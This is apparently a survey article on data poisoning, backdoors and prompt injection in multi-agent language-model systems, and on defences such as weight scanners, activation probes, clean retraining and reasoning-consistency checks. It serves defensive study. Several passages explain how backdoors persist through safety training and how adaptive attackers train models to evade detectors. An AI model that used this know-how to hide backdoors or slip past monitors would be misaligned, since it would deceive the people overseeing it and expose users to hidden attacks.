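# Defences against data poisoning and backdoor attacks in multi-agent systems of language models

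## How multi-agent systems work and how they are attacked

A multi-agent system of language models is a group of two or more AI agents that work together on a task. Each agent is a language model with a role, such as researcher or reviewer, and often has a memory of earlier work and tools such as web search or a code interpreter. Developers use these systems to divide long jobs among specialists or to have several agents check one another's answers. The channels through which agents share work can also carry planted falsehoods and hostile instructions. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 197 works on this problem.

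Yang and colleagues count a system as multi-agent if at least two separately addressable participants can affect one another through messages, shared memory, joint decisions or delegated actions. Eight copies of the same model qualify if they can write to one another, but a planner, critic and verifier that all run inside one participant do not.

### Agents, channels and topologies

For example, a system might use eight agents to answer a multiple-choice question. They all run on the same model, but one has a search tool, another has a calculator, and each keeps notes on earlier questions. Each agent first writes an answer with its reasons. It then reads the messages it receives from other agents and writes again, keeping or changing its answer. After three such rounds, the system counts the eight answers and returns the most common one.

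Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, tested a defence on groups much like this one and described them in a notation that later papers reuse. The system is a graph $G = (V, E)$. The nodes $V$ are the agents $C_1, \ldots, C_N$, and the edges $E$ are the message channels, each with a direction. An agent has four parts: the underlying model, a role, a memory and a set of tools. In round $t$, agent $i$ produces the output

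$$R_i^{(t)} = C_i\left(P_{sys}^{(t)},\ \{q\} \cup \{R_j^{(t)} : C_j \text{ sends to } C_i\}\right)$$

where $q$ is the user's question and $P_{sys}$ is the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell the agent its role. Each agent waits until the agents that write to it have finished (which presupposes that the channels form no loop within a round). An aggregation function then turns all the outputs into one answer. It may be a majority vote or a summary by a further agent, and some systems simply take whatever the last agent wrote.

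A system's topology is the pattern of channels between its agents. In a chain, each agent receives the output of the one before it. In a star, a central agent exchanges messages with all the others, which have no direct channels to each other. A tree branches from a root through intermediate agents. Experimenters create a random topology by drawing the channels by chance. Wang and colleagues used five densities from 0.2 to 1.0. At 1.0, every agent has a channel to every other, which is also called a mesh. *MESA* (2026), a study of which channels matter most for security, lists the star (which it calls a "hub"), chain, hierarchy, ring and mesh among the shapes that recur in deployed software. It adds two kinds of random graph with seven agents each, one that spreads the channels fairly evenly and one that gives most of them to a few agents.

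Topology limits how far one bad message can travel. An agent is compromised if the attacker controls it or has directly corrupted it. A compromised agent at the start of a chain can influence every agent after it, while one at the end can influence only the final output. In a star, a compromised central agent reaches every other agent in one step, but a compromised outer agent reaches the others only if the central agent passes its message on.

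*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) puts this kind of influence into equations. For an outer agent $i$ in a star with centre $c$, the belief in the next round is

$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma s_i + (1-\gamma)\left[\alpha b_i(t) + (1-\alpha) b_c(t)\right]$$

Here $s_i$ is the agent's own fixed opinion, $\gamma$ is its stubbornness, and $\alpha$ is the weight it gives its current belief relative to the centre's. If the centre's belief never changes and the outer agent has no stubbornness ($\gamma = 0$), the gap between them is multiplied by $\alpha$ every round, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ only an eighth of it remains after three rounds. With some stubbornness, the outer agent settles between its own fixed opinion and the centre's. Real agents argue in prose rather than follow a formula, but the model helps explain why a single agent that never yields can move a group towards its position.

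### Poisoning, backdoors and prompt injection

Most of the vocabulary comes from older research on attacks against machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls part of a model's training data. Researchers who study agents use the word more widely. Wang and colleagues, for instance, also write about poisoning an agent's memory with false conversation records and poisoning external databases. In this wider sense, data poisoning means planting false or malicious content in data that a model trains on, retrieves or remembers. This definition fits multi-agent systems better because an agent can act on a planted document as soon as it reads it.

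A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. An attacker can install one by poisoning the training data or by altering the model's weights (the learned numbers inside it). Vassilev and colleagues call the second method model poisoning. They note that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or it would degrade the model's ordinary work and make users suspicious. Because the trigger is rare, routine testing also tends to miss backdoors. Poisoning can also make a model worse overall, or wrong about a few chosen inputs.

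Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the agent follows as if it were a legitimate instruction. It does not change the model's weights. Applications join trusted instructions and untrusted material into a single stream of text, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call this fault "instruction boundary collapse". In direct prompt injection the user types the text, while in indirect prompt injection it sits in a web page, file or tool reply that the attacker controls. In August 2026 the security non-profit OWASP ranked prompt injection as the top risk of language model applications for the third year running, although recorded incidents are still relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

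These categories overlap. A planted document that misstates a company's revenue is poisoned data. If it also tells the agent reading it what to do, it is an indirect prompt injection as well. Surveys also classify the attacks differently. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) puts backdoors and poisoning under "model compromise", but lists the poisoning of retrieved documents under attacks on systems and privacy. The distinction between injections and backdoors matters to defenders because the clean-up differs. Deleting a hostile document removes the source of an injection, though copies may survive in memory, while a backdoor stays until someone repairs or replaces the model.

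### Four points of entry

To attack through training data or weights, an attacker needs write access to a dataset on which someone will train, or to the model file before the developer installs it. The attacker needs no access to the running system, apart from some way of getting the trigger into an input later. These attacks can do more damage in multi-agent systems because the agents often share a model. If all eight agents in the example run on the same backdoored model, a trigger that reaches all of them can change every vote at once. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that when agents share models, prompts or sources, their agreement can seem to be stronger evidence than it is.

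Attacks through retrieved documents and tools require less of the attacker, who has to control only an outside resource that an agent will read, such as a web page, a file in a knowledge base, the reply of an online service or even the description of a tool. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, compared this route with others in a system that processed company filings to the US securities regulator. In that system, an orchestrator handed out work to five specialist agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and final output. Paul and Nandy tried 50 attack texts on each of 14 routes and counted how often the target agent acted outside its permitted scope. Content from documents and tools succeeded in 43% of attempts, compared with 31% for messages between agents, 28% for manipulation of the orchestrator's coordination and 19% for direct user input.

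Those percentages are a better guide to how the routes rank than to the absolute risk today. Paul and Nandy ran every route on three models from 2024 and reported the highest rate among the three. They reworked attack texts that failed in early rounds, but the final set was fixed, so an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, might do better.

An attacker can poison an agent's stored memory by writing to the database directly or by supplying content that the agent decides to save. Wang and colleagues simulated the result by placing false messages in one agent's memory, which that agent then used to argue with the others. Yang and colleagues point out that a saved record can renew the attack's influence after the original exchange has ended, and where agents share a memory, a different agent may be the next to read it. OWASP (2025) lists memory poisoning separately from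 insecure communication between agents and from cascading failures, and describes cases in which it changed an agent's behaviour long after the first contact.

Messages between agents give attackers an entry point that a single agent lacks. To exploit it directly, an attacker must control one of the agents or the infrastructure that carries the messages. Yang and colleagues describe studies in which the attacker intercepts and rewrites messages in transit without compromising the agents at either end. Messages can also spread an attack that began elsewhere. In an example from Paul and Nandy, the compliance agent reads a malicious tool reply and sends a corrupted approval to the orchestrator, which passes it on without checking it again.

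*INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent infected if it is outside the attacker's control, answered correctly at the start and answers wrongly in a later round. Distinguishing infected agents from compromised ones matters for repair, since Zhou and colleagues found that infected agents keep spreading the false claim after the defence has dealt with the compromised agent.

Many experiments in this field start with an attacker already inside the system. Wang and colleagues assign some agents the role of attacker and have them feed misinformation to the others. They classify this as "prompt injection", even though no outside text has to get past any agent. Such tests show how a group behaves when it contains a malicious agent, but little about how hard it is to get one into the group.

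### What interaction adds

Some failures in a group of agents can also happen to a single agent. For example, an agent that follows instructions on a hostile web page would probably follow them alone too. Yang and colleagues call an effect inherited if it stays much the same when the connection between agents is removed. They call it amplified if a single agent can suffer it but interaction makes it more likely, longer-lasting or more damaging. Other effects exist only because of interaction. Some of these appear when several harmless-looking pieces are combined, and others violate a property that only a group can have, such as the independence of its votes.

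To tell inherited effects from amplified ones, an evaluation needs a matched run with a single agent, but few include one. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 100 harmful web-browsing tasks, first as a lone agent and then as a star. The star had an orchestrator and four specialists, each limited to one kind of browser action. The lone agent completed 10% of the tasks, and the star completed 31%. The orchestrator split each request into small steps, and the specialists carried out steps that looked harmless on their own. Refusals at the planning stage fell from 75% to 45%.

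Yet the star was not the culprit as such. When the orchestrator handed its plan to a single executor, completion dropped to 5%, below the lone agent's rate, and when it directed the executor one action at a time the figure was 3%. So interaction can lower risk as well as raise it, depending on who sees the whole task. (In these tests the user was openly malicious and nobody had poisoned anything. They bear on the mechanism, and the rates would not carry over to poisoned data.)

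*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) gives the clearest example of a weakness created by interaction between agents. CaMeL is a design that tracks which data came from untrusted sources and restricts what that data can trigger. When every agent had its own CaMeL protection, attacks succeeded in only 0.2% of cases on average, over 949 attacked tasks for each model. In every successful attack, untrusted data crossed from one agent to another, a boundary that doesn't exist in a single-agent system, and the receiving agent treated it as trusted. Stronger protection inside each agent would not have prevented these attacks, because the label marking the data as untrusted was lost between agents.

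Paul and Nandy's evidence is harder to classify. They argue that the failure in their compliance example cannot occur in a single-model system. This is true of the later step, in which the tainted approval is passed on to another agent, but the first step, in which an agent obeys a tool reply, is a familiar weakness of single agents. They ran no single-agent comparison, so we can't tell from their 31% figure for messages between agents how much of the harm came from interaction.

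### Measuring an attack and a defence

The agent-level attack success rate (ASR) is the share of agents that behave wrongly. If two of the eight agents in the earlier example end the third round with a wrong answer, the ASR is 2/8, or 25%. If the other six agree on the right answer, the majority vote is still correct and the task counts as defended. The defence success rate, which Zhou and colleagues abbreviate as MDSR, is the share of tasks that are defended.

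The same ASR can occur with very different MDSRs. If eight agents answer ten questions and two agents are wrong on every question, 20 of the 80 answers are wrong, so the ASR is 25%, but the majority is always right and the MDSR is 100%. If instead five agents are wrong on four of the questions and none on the other six, the ASR is still 25%, but the majority is wrong on four questions and the MDSR falls to 60%. A defence can therefore improve one measure and barely change the other.

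A majority is also a questionable measure of defence when agents act instead of voting. For attacks through tools, Zhou and colleagues count a case as defended if most agents resist. If two of eight agents send private data to a stranger, the case still counts as defended, even though the data have leaked.

Agent-level ASR also counts any wrong answer, whatever the cause. In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents answering commonsense questions, Wang and colleagues recorded an ASR of 29% at round 0, before discussion began. Some of that is probably ordinary error, so the change from one round to the next is more informative than the level. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ASR is instead the share of attacks that succeed, so an ASR of 25% there is not directly comparable to 25% of agents giving wrong answers.

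A detector's true positive rate is the share of malicious items that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Both depend on what counts as malicious. Suppose one of the two wrong agents is compromised and the other infected, and a detector flags both. If infected agents count as malicious, the detector has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0%. If only the compromised agent counts, the true positive rate is still 100%, but the detector has wrongly flagged one of the seven harmless agents, a false positive rate of 14%. Zhou and colleagues observe that some published detectors look only for the original attackers, while others group infected agents with them.

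## Checking models and training data before use

Developers can look for poisoned training data and tampered weights before any agent starts work, but the checks they can run depend on what they can access. Those who train a model can inspect its training data. Those who download an open-weight model have the weights but rarely the data, and those who use a model through an API (an online interface) usually have neither, so they can only send inputs and study the outputs.

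### How much poison an attacker needs

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge body of mostly public web text, then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller set of examples. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the pretraining text. For a large model, even a small percentage is more text than an attacker could practically write. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption.

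The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (learned weights) from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every set-up three times, for 72 models in all.

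The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough to raise perplexity by more than 200 at every model size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

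Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the researchers did not test backdoors that make an agent misuse its tools, or whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a different attack, which gives a model a hidden attitude towards a subject. In that attack, the share of poison seemed to matter more than the count, because 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Both mixtures were 40% poison, though the effect may simply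 have levelled off. The finding that attacks need a near-constant number of poisoned examples is therefore well supported for simple trigger-and-response backdoors, but less certain in other cases.

### Filtering and tracing training data

Such small numbers of poisoned documents make filtering hard. Suppose a pretraining dataset has 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. A filter that catches all 250 and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents would flag about 2.6 million, and only about one in 10,000 of those would be poisoned. A developer can do without 1% of web text, but nobody could review the flagged documents by hand to find out whether an attack had taken place.

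Two older methods, spectral signatures and activation clustering, look for poisoned examples by their effect on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and records its activations on each example. Poisoned examples may form a small cluster of their own or lie far from the rest in an unusual direction. The defender removes them and retrains the model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that this requires the full training set, and that most backdoor defences began with image classifiers. With an image classifier, a defender can compare examples that share a label, but open-ended text has no fixed list of labels.

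Much of the data for training agents consists of trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent using tools to finish a task. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), an attacker can plant material in the environment where someone collects trajectories, so that the malicious behaviour is recorded as a normal example. When researchers used mainstream safety tools to screen data poisoned in this way, the tools classified every sample as benign. This is plausible because a record of an agent sending a file looks harmless unless the reader knows that nobody asked the agent to send it.

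Tracing each document to its source lets a developer leave out data from unknown suppliers, or find and remove a bad batch after a warning. It helps less with reputable sources that anyone can edit. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. They also cite an attack in which a model learns a response to prompts that never appear in its training data, so even a perfect search of the data for the trigger would find nothing.

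### Verifying where weights came from

The basic check on a downloaded model is a checksum, a short code computed from the file. If it matches the code the developer got from a trusted source, the file has not changed since the publisher computed that code. A digital signature adds evidence of who published the file, and lineage tools trace which earlier model the downloaded one came from.

These checks catch a swapped or altered file, but not a backdoor that was present when the publisher signed the file. A company that unknowingly fine-tunes a model on poisoned data will still produce a valid signature. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes this as a gap between authenticating a model's source and establishing how it behaves. Developers who use a model through an API can't run even these checks, so they have to trust the provider.

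Model files can also contain ordinary malicious code that runs when someone loads them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats this as a separate problem, for which conventional malware scanners are the first line of defence. These scanners do not find behaviour hidden in the weights.

### Scanning weights for backdoors

Microsoft's scanner needs the model files but no training data, clean comparison model or knowledge of the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner, which relies on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and samples the model's output under 510 different settings. The output often includes fragments of training data. The scanner then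 groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.

Next it scores each candidate string $x$ by adding it to a set $P$ of ordinary prompts:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{attn}(x,p) + \delta L_{ent}(x,p) + \zeta L_{div}(x,p)\right]$$

Here $L_{attn}$ measures how much attention (the mechanism that sets how strongly one token influences another) flows from the prompt to the candidate. $L_{ent}$ measures the randomness of the output, and $L_{div}$ measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. The Greek letters are weights. A real trigger tends to lower all three terms, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt and switches to a narrow, unusual response. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests whether any of them sharply changes the model's answers.

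Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. The clean sample was small, so even a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

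Some misses occurred because the trigger was not among the recurring strings, and others because it was but did not reach the top ten. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that the method is designed for fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond less readily to near-matches. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised poison in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of it.

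If the developer also has the clean base model from which someone fine-tuned the suspect, subtracting one set of weights from the other shows exactly what changed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used this difference to look for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. For every token $v$ in the vocabulary, the method computes a score $s_v$ for how strongly the changed weights respond to it. Raw scores are nearly useless, because even two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base rank tokens similarly (a correlation of 0.78). Khilar therefore used a handful of clean fine-tunes to find the normal mean $\mu_v$ and spread $\sigma_v$ for each token, and ranked tokens by

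$$z_v = \frac{s_v - \mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

The top-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, both with well under a billion parameters. But when Khilar simulated an adaptive attacker by training the model to keep this statistic low, the method failed in every test and the backdoor worked as well as before.

Weight analysis also may not scale to larger models. Khilar cites a detector that separated poisoned from clean model add-ons with an AUC of 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters, but only 0.65 at 7 billion. (AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Khilar also quotes a similar conclusion from TrojAI, a US government research programme on hidden backdoors, that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

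Petrowitsch and colleagues tested several methods for finding what fine-tuning had changed in backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. Some methods compare weights, and others compare activations or outputs on ordinary text. Each produces a ranked list of words, and the researchers checked how high a word naming the hidden behaviour appeared. The best method, which compares weights, put such a word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Attackers who trained the model to behave normally on clean inputs defeated the methods that compare activations or outputs, but not those that compare weights. Other changes to the training or the weights defeated the weight comparisons but not the other methods, and no single method resisted both kinds of evasion.

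Petrowitsch and colleagues call their score a yardstick rather than a detector, because a real auditor would not know which word to look for. They also trained control models on harmless examples containing the trigger. A weight comparison designed to find triggers ranked the trigger just as high in a control as in the backdoored model, so auditors would still need to test whether a suspicious word activates a backdoor.

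Finding a backdoor's trigger is harder without a clean base model. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and assumed that the defender knows which bad behaviour to look for but has no reference model. Three gradient-based search methods never recovered the planted trigger, and instead found general-purpose strings that break the model's safety training. Trying about 24,000 candidate strings and ranking them by how often they caused the bad behaviour did recover the trigger wherever the backdoor worked, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. This shows that a defender can confirm a trigger that is already among the candidates, which is much easier than finding an unknown phrase of several words.

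Some scanners' thresholds make it hard to decide which models to reject. Tanveer's scanner labelled four of five backdoored files "backdoored", and labelled the fifth "suspicious" along with all 17 clean files. A developer who rejects only files labelled "backdoored" gets a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 0%. Rejecting "suspicious" files too would catch the fifth backdoored file but also block all 17 clean ones.

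Scanning through an API is possible in some cases. BAIT tries to reconstruct the malicious output, rather than the trigger, from the probabilities that a model assigns to its next tokens. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a test of BAIT on 125 models, including three closed OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. All the poisoned models had fixed sentences as triggers and outputs, so the test does not cover an agent that chooses a different harmful action each time. BAIT did somewhat worse than Microsoft's scanner when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both on their own models. It detected 77% of the backdoored Llama models, while Microsoft's scanner detected 83%.

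### Reading a model's activations

Much of this research responds to *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 Anthropic paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They planted backdoors in language models and then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, which rewards good behaviour on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. The backdoors remained, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

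Anthropic researchers found that a simple classifier could often detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. To build the classifier, the defender runs the model on contrasting pairs of prompts, records the activations and finds the direction in which they differ. The classifier then scores each new input by how far its activations lie in that direction. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports AUC values above 0.99 for these classifiers, even when the prompt pairs were generic and unrelated to the trigger.

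The classifier is less useful before deployment because it recognises misbehaviour as it begins, so a pre-use test can detect a backdoor only if one of the test prompts triggers it. It is better suited to monitoring a running system, provided the operator hosts the model and can read its activations. Results on the original sleeper agents may also overstate its effectiveness, since nobody had trained those models to evade such a classifier. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite work in which attackers who anticipate activation-based defences get around them.

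Later work has tried to drop the need for the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues take a clean public model, which need not be the suspect's exact base, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts. The copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but has no examples from which to learn the hidden part. The defender then feeds a larger set of prompts to both models and scores each prompt $x$ by the gap between them, added up over the layers $\ell$:

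$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \left\| h_\ell^{copy}(x) - h_\ell^{suspect}(x) \right\|_2$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$. Prompts near the trigger in meaning also get high scores, so reading the top of the list can give away the subject of the backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts in this way for each suspect model. On a scale where 1 means that all the relevant groups come first, the rankings for the eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random order. The lowest score was for a copy of the original sleeper agent, whose trigger is an arbitrary string with few other phrases close to it in meaning. The researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some. That assumption is fair for common topics but doubtful for obscure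 ones.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who tried to keep the suspect model's activations close to the clean model's, and found that this weakened the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that a similar attack defeated their activation comparisons with little downside for the attacker. The results may differ because Petrowitsch and colleagues tested with ordinary text, while Haselhorst and colleagues included prompts near the trigger, where hidden behaviour is harder to disguise.

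### Retraining on clean data

A developer who cannot find a backdoor can still try to remove it by fine-tuning the model on data known to be clean. This requires suitable data and either the model's weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning. The results on agents have been poor. *BadAgent* (2024) planted backdoors in agents that operated computers and shopped online, and attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on clean data. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), which mainly proposes a check on a running agent's reasoning, also fine-tuned a backdoored database agent on ordinary conversations. After three passes over 3,000 conversations, triggered attacks still succeeded 93% of the time.

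The effect of clean fine-tuning varies with the set-up. In *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (2024), a study of models that make decisions for robots and vehicles, it cut attack success by 42%. Training on triggered inputs with the correct responses removed the backdoor altogether, but that requires knowing the trigger. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) offers an explanation for the partial effect, which is that fine-tuning does little to undo the link between the trigger's words and the bad behaviour if those words rarely appear in the clean data. This may also explain why general conversations did so little for the database agent.

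Newer methods do better by giving the training something specific to erase. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) had the defender install a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger. In 115 experiments on tool-using agents built on Qwen3-8B, installing the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the original trigger still worked but set off the defender's planted action instead.

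The second stage removed most of what was left. In 35 of the 40 runs that the researchers measured in detail, the original attack's success rate fell below 5%. The first stage was less effective on models with several backdoors, erasing only about 36%. After treatment, the internal activations still showed traces of the original trigger, so the model may still recognise it without acting on it. Huang and colleagues used one base model and chose both the attacker's and the defender's backdoors from the same short list, which probably makes removal easier than it would be for a backdoor from outside that list. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes another promising approach, targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well while the defender disturbs its activations. In tests, it improved removal without any knowledge of the trigger.

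### One shared model or several

Checking is simpler when all the agents share one base model, because one thorough scan covers them all until someone changes the weights. But if the scan misses a backdoor, every agent has it. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly note that, when models are shared in general, compromising one popular model can affect many downstream users.

Using several models spreads the risk but gives the developer more to check. Suppose each supplier's model has a 2% chance of carrying a backdoor that passes every check. If eight agents share one model, there is a 2% chance that all eight carry the backdoor. If they use four models from independent suppliers, the chance that at least one model has a backdoor is $1 - 0.98^4$, or about 8%, while the chance that all four do is tiny. Whether using several models is safer depends on what one bad agent can do. The other agents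 may outvote it if their errors are not correlated, but voting doesn't help if the bad agent can send payments by itself.

The suppliers may not be independent either. Two models with different names can be fine-tunes of the same base, and rival companies train their models on much of the same public web text. Since Souly and colleagues found that the same 250 poisoned documents worked on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, one set of planted pages could plausibly affect several models at once. A developer who wants variety therefore has to check each model's lineage as well as its brand name.

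Fine-tuning agents for their roles adds more components to check. Eight agents on one base model may each have an adapter, a small separate file of weight changes, and any of these adapters could contain a backdoor. However, Tanveer notes that a developer can inspect or remove each adapter separately.

Checking more models also produces more false alarms and requires more reference material. A scanner with a 5% false positive rate would wrongly flag at least one of four clean models about 19% of the time. Khilar's method would need a trusted base and a set of clean fine-tunes for each model family. These estimates rest on tests of single models. Neither the scanning studies nor Huang and colleagues tested a group of interacting agents that share a backdoored base model, so any claim about how the backdoor would affect such a group is an inference.

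## Comparing an agent's reasoning with its answers and actions

A backdoor that passes every check before deployment may still be detectable when its trigger appears. Most agents write out some reasoning before they answer or act. A backdoor links the trigger directly to an output without reasoning that justifies it, so the written reasoning may support one result while the agent delivers another. A defender can look for this mismatch without knowing the trigger or having the weights or training data that most pre-deployment scans require.

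In *Chain-of-Scrutiny*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to single models. They showed the model an example that works through every option before choosing one, and asked it to answer in the same way. GPT-4 then flagged the input if the reasoning contradicted the model's original answer or mentioned a trigger or special rule, or if the new answer differed from the original. On four sets of multiple-choice questions, this caught about 72% to 95% of triggered inputs. The false positive rate was 3% to 28% on three of the sets, but 57% to 77% on the fourth, which consists of arithmetic problems.

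Models often change their answer to an arithmetic problem when they reason it through, and the method treated every change as a sign of attack. Li and colleagues suggest comparing the reasoning only with the answer that follows it. That would lower both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate, but the model answers the additional missed triggered inputs correctly after reasoning.

### Thoughts, actions and instructions

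*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* proposes ReAgent, a defence that adapts the idea to agents that act. At step $i$, such an agent writes a thought $T_i$ (say, that it needs to find a certain file), takes an action $A_i$ (a command that lists a folder) and receives the result. ReAgent's first check tests at every step whether $A_i$ is consistent with $T_i$. An agent fails this check if it writes about searching a file and then issues a command to delete it.

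The second check runs once the agent has finished the task. The model reads the whole series of thoughts and works backwards to the instruction they seem to serve:

$$I' = M(T_1, \ldots, T_n)$$

It then compares the reconstructed instruction $I'$ with the user's real instruction $I$. If the agent's thoughts included a plan for a deletion the user never requested, that deletion should appear in $I'$ but not in $I$.

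Both checks use the agent's own model as the judge, with a few worked examples in its prompt. The model must also explain each verdict, a requirement that cut the false positive rate from 38% to 6% in one test. Standard measures of text similarity did poorly as judges, because a malicious plan may change only a word or two of the instruction, such as the brand of a product.

Each check is meant to catch attacks that the other misses. If the attacker plants the malicious behaviour only in the agent's actions, the actions no longer match the thoughts. If the attacker plants it in the thoughts as well, it should appear in the reconstructed instruction. The developers tested both kinds of backdoor on agents for file management, databases and online shopping. They built the agents on GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, and poisoned half of the fine-tuning data. The ASR in the table is the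 share of malicious actions that escaped detection, and each range covers the three models.

| Task | Backdoor in | ASR with ReAgent | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| File management | actions only | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| File management | thoughts and actions | 24–30% | 4–5% |
| Database | actions only | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Database | thoughts and actions | 4–10% | 6–8% |
| Shopping | actions only | 10–48% | 12–22% |
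| Shopping | thoughts and actions | 12–37% | 16–24% |

Other defences did much worse than ReAgent. Rephrasing the user's instruction left the attack success rate (ASR) between 46% and 99%, and checking whether several sampled responses agreed left it between 52% and 94%. ReAgent seems to work better with a stronger model. With GPT-4o on file management, it had an ASR of 12% and a false positive rate of 6%.

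The shopping agents produced the most false alarms. Some came from loose reconstructions, such as turning a limit of $40 into "within my price range", and others from trivial differences in wording. With GPT-3.5-Turbo and a backdoor in both thoughts and actions, if 10 of 1,000 shopping tasks contained a trigger, ReAgent would catch about nine of them and also flag about 168 harmless tasks.

An operator could hold each action until the first check approves it, but the second check runs only after the agent has deleted the records or bought the shoes. The second check was more effective against backdoors in both thoughts and actions, so for those attacks ReAgent partly serves to detect damage after it has happened.

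ReAgent also has trouble detecting a malicious action that fits the instruction. If the user asks for shoes and names no brand, an agent that always buys the attacker's preferred brand has still done what the user asked. In a multi-agent system, an agent's instructions often come from another agent, and a worker that carries out an order from a compromised orchestrator would probably pass both checks, since its thoughts, actions and instruction all agree. ReAgent's developers tested it only on single agents.

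### Agents that inspect one another

ReAgent relies on a suspect model to judge itself, but in a multi-agent system other models could judge it. This area of research is young, and in their survey Xu and colleagues rated defences centred on the language model as well established but work on the risks of interaction between agents as largely exploratory.

*PeerGuard* (Fan and Li, 2025) adds a consistency check to a debate between two agents. In the first round, each agent answers the question using a template that has it restate the question, assess every option and then draw a conclusion. In the second round, each agent reads the other's response, agrees or disagrees with the answer, and looks for contradictions between the reasoning and the final choice. In the third, each agent revises its answer in light of the other's comments, as in an ordinary debate. The agents check for contradictions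 only once because the check is meant to detect an attack rather than improve the answer.

The tests used pairs of GPT-4o agents and pairs of Llama 3 70B agents on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, common sense and science. A poisoned agent had hidden instructions in its prompt to choose a fixed option whenever the trigger appeared. Without a defence, it chose that option on at least 92% of triggered questions. Neither agent had information about whether the other was poisoned. The ranges below cover the different question sets and, where relevant, both agents.

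| Setting | Model | True positive rate | False positive rate |
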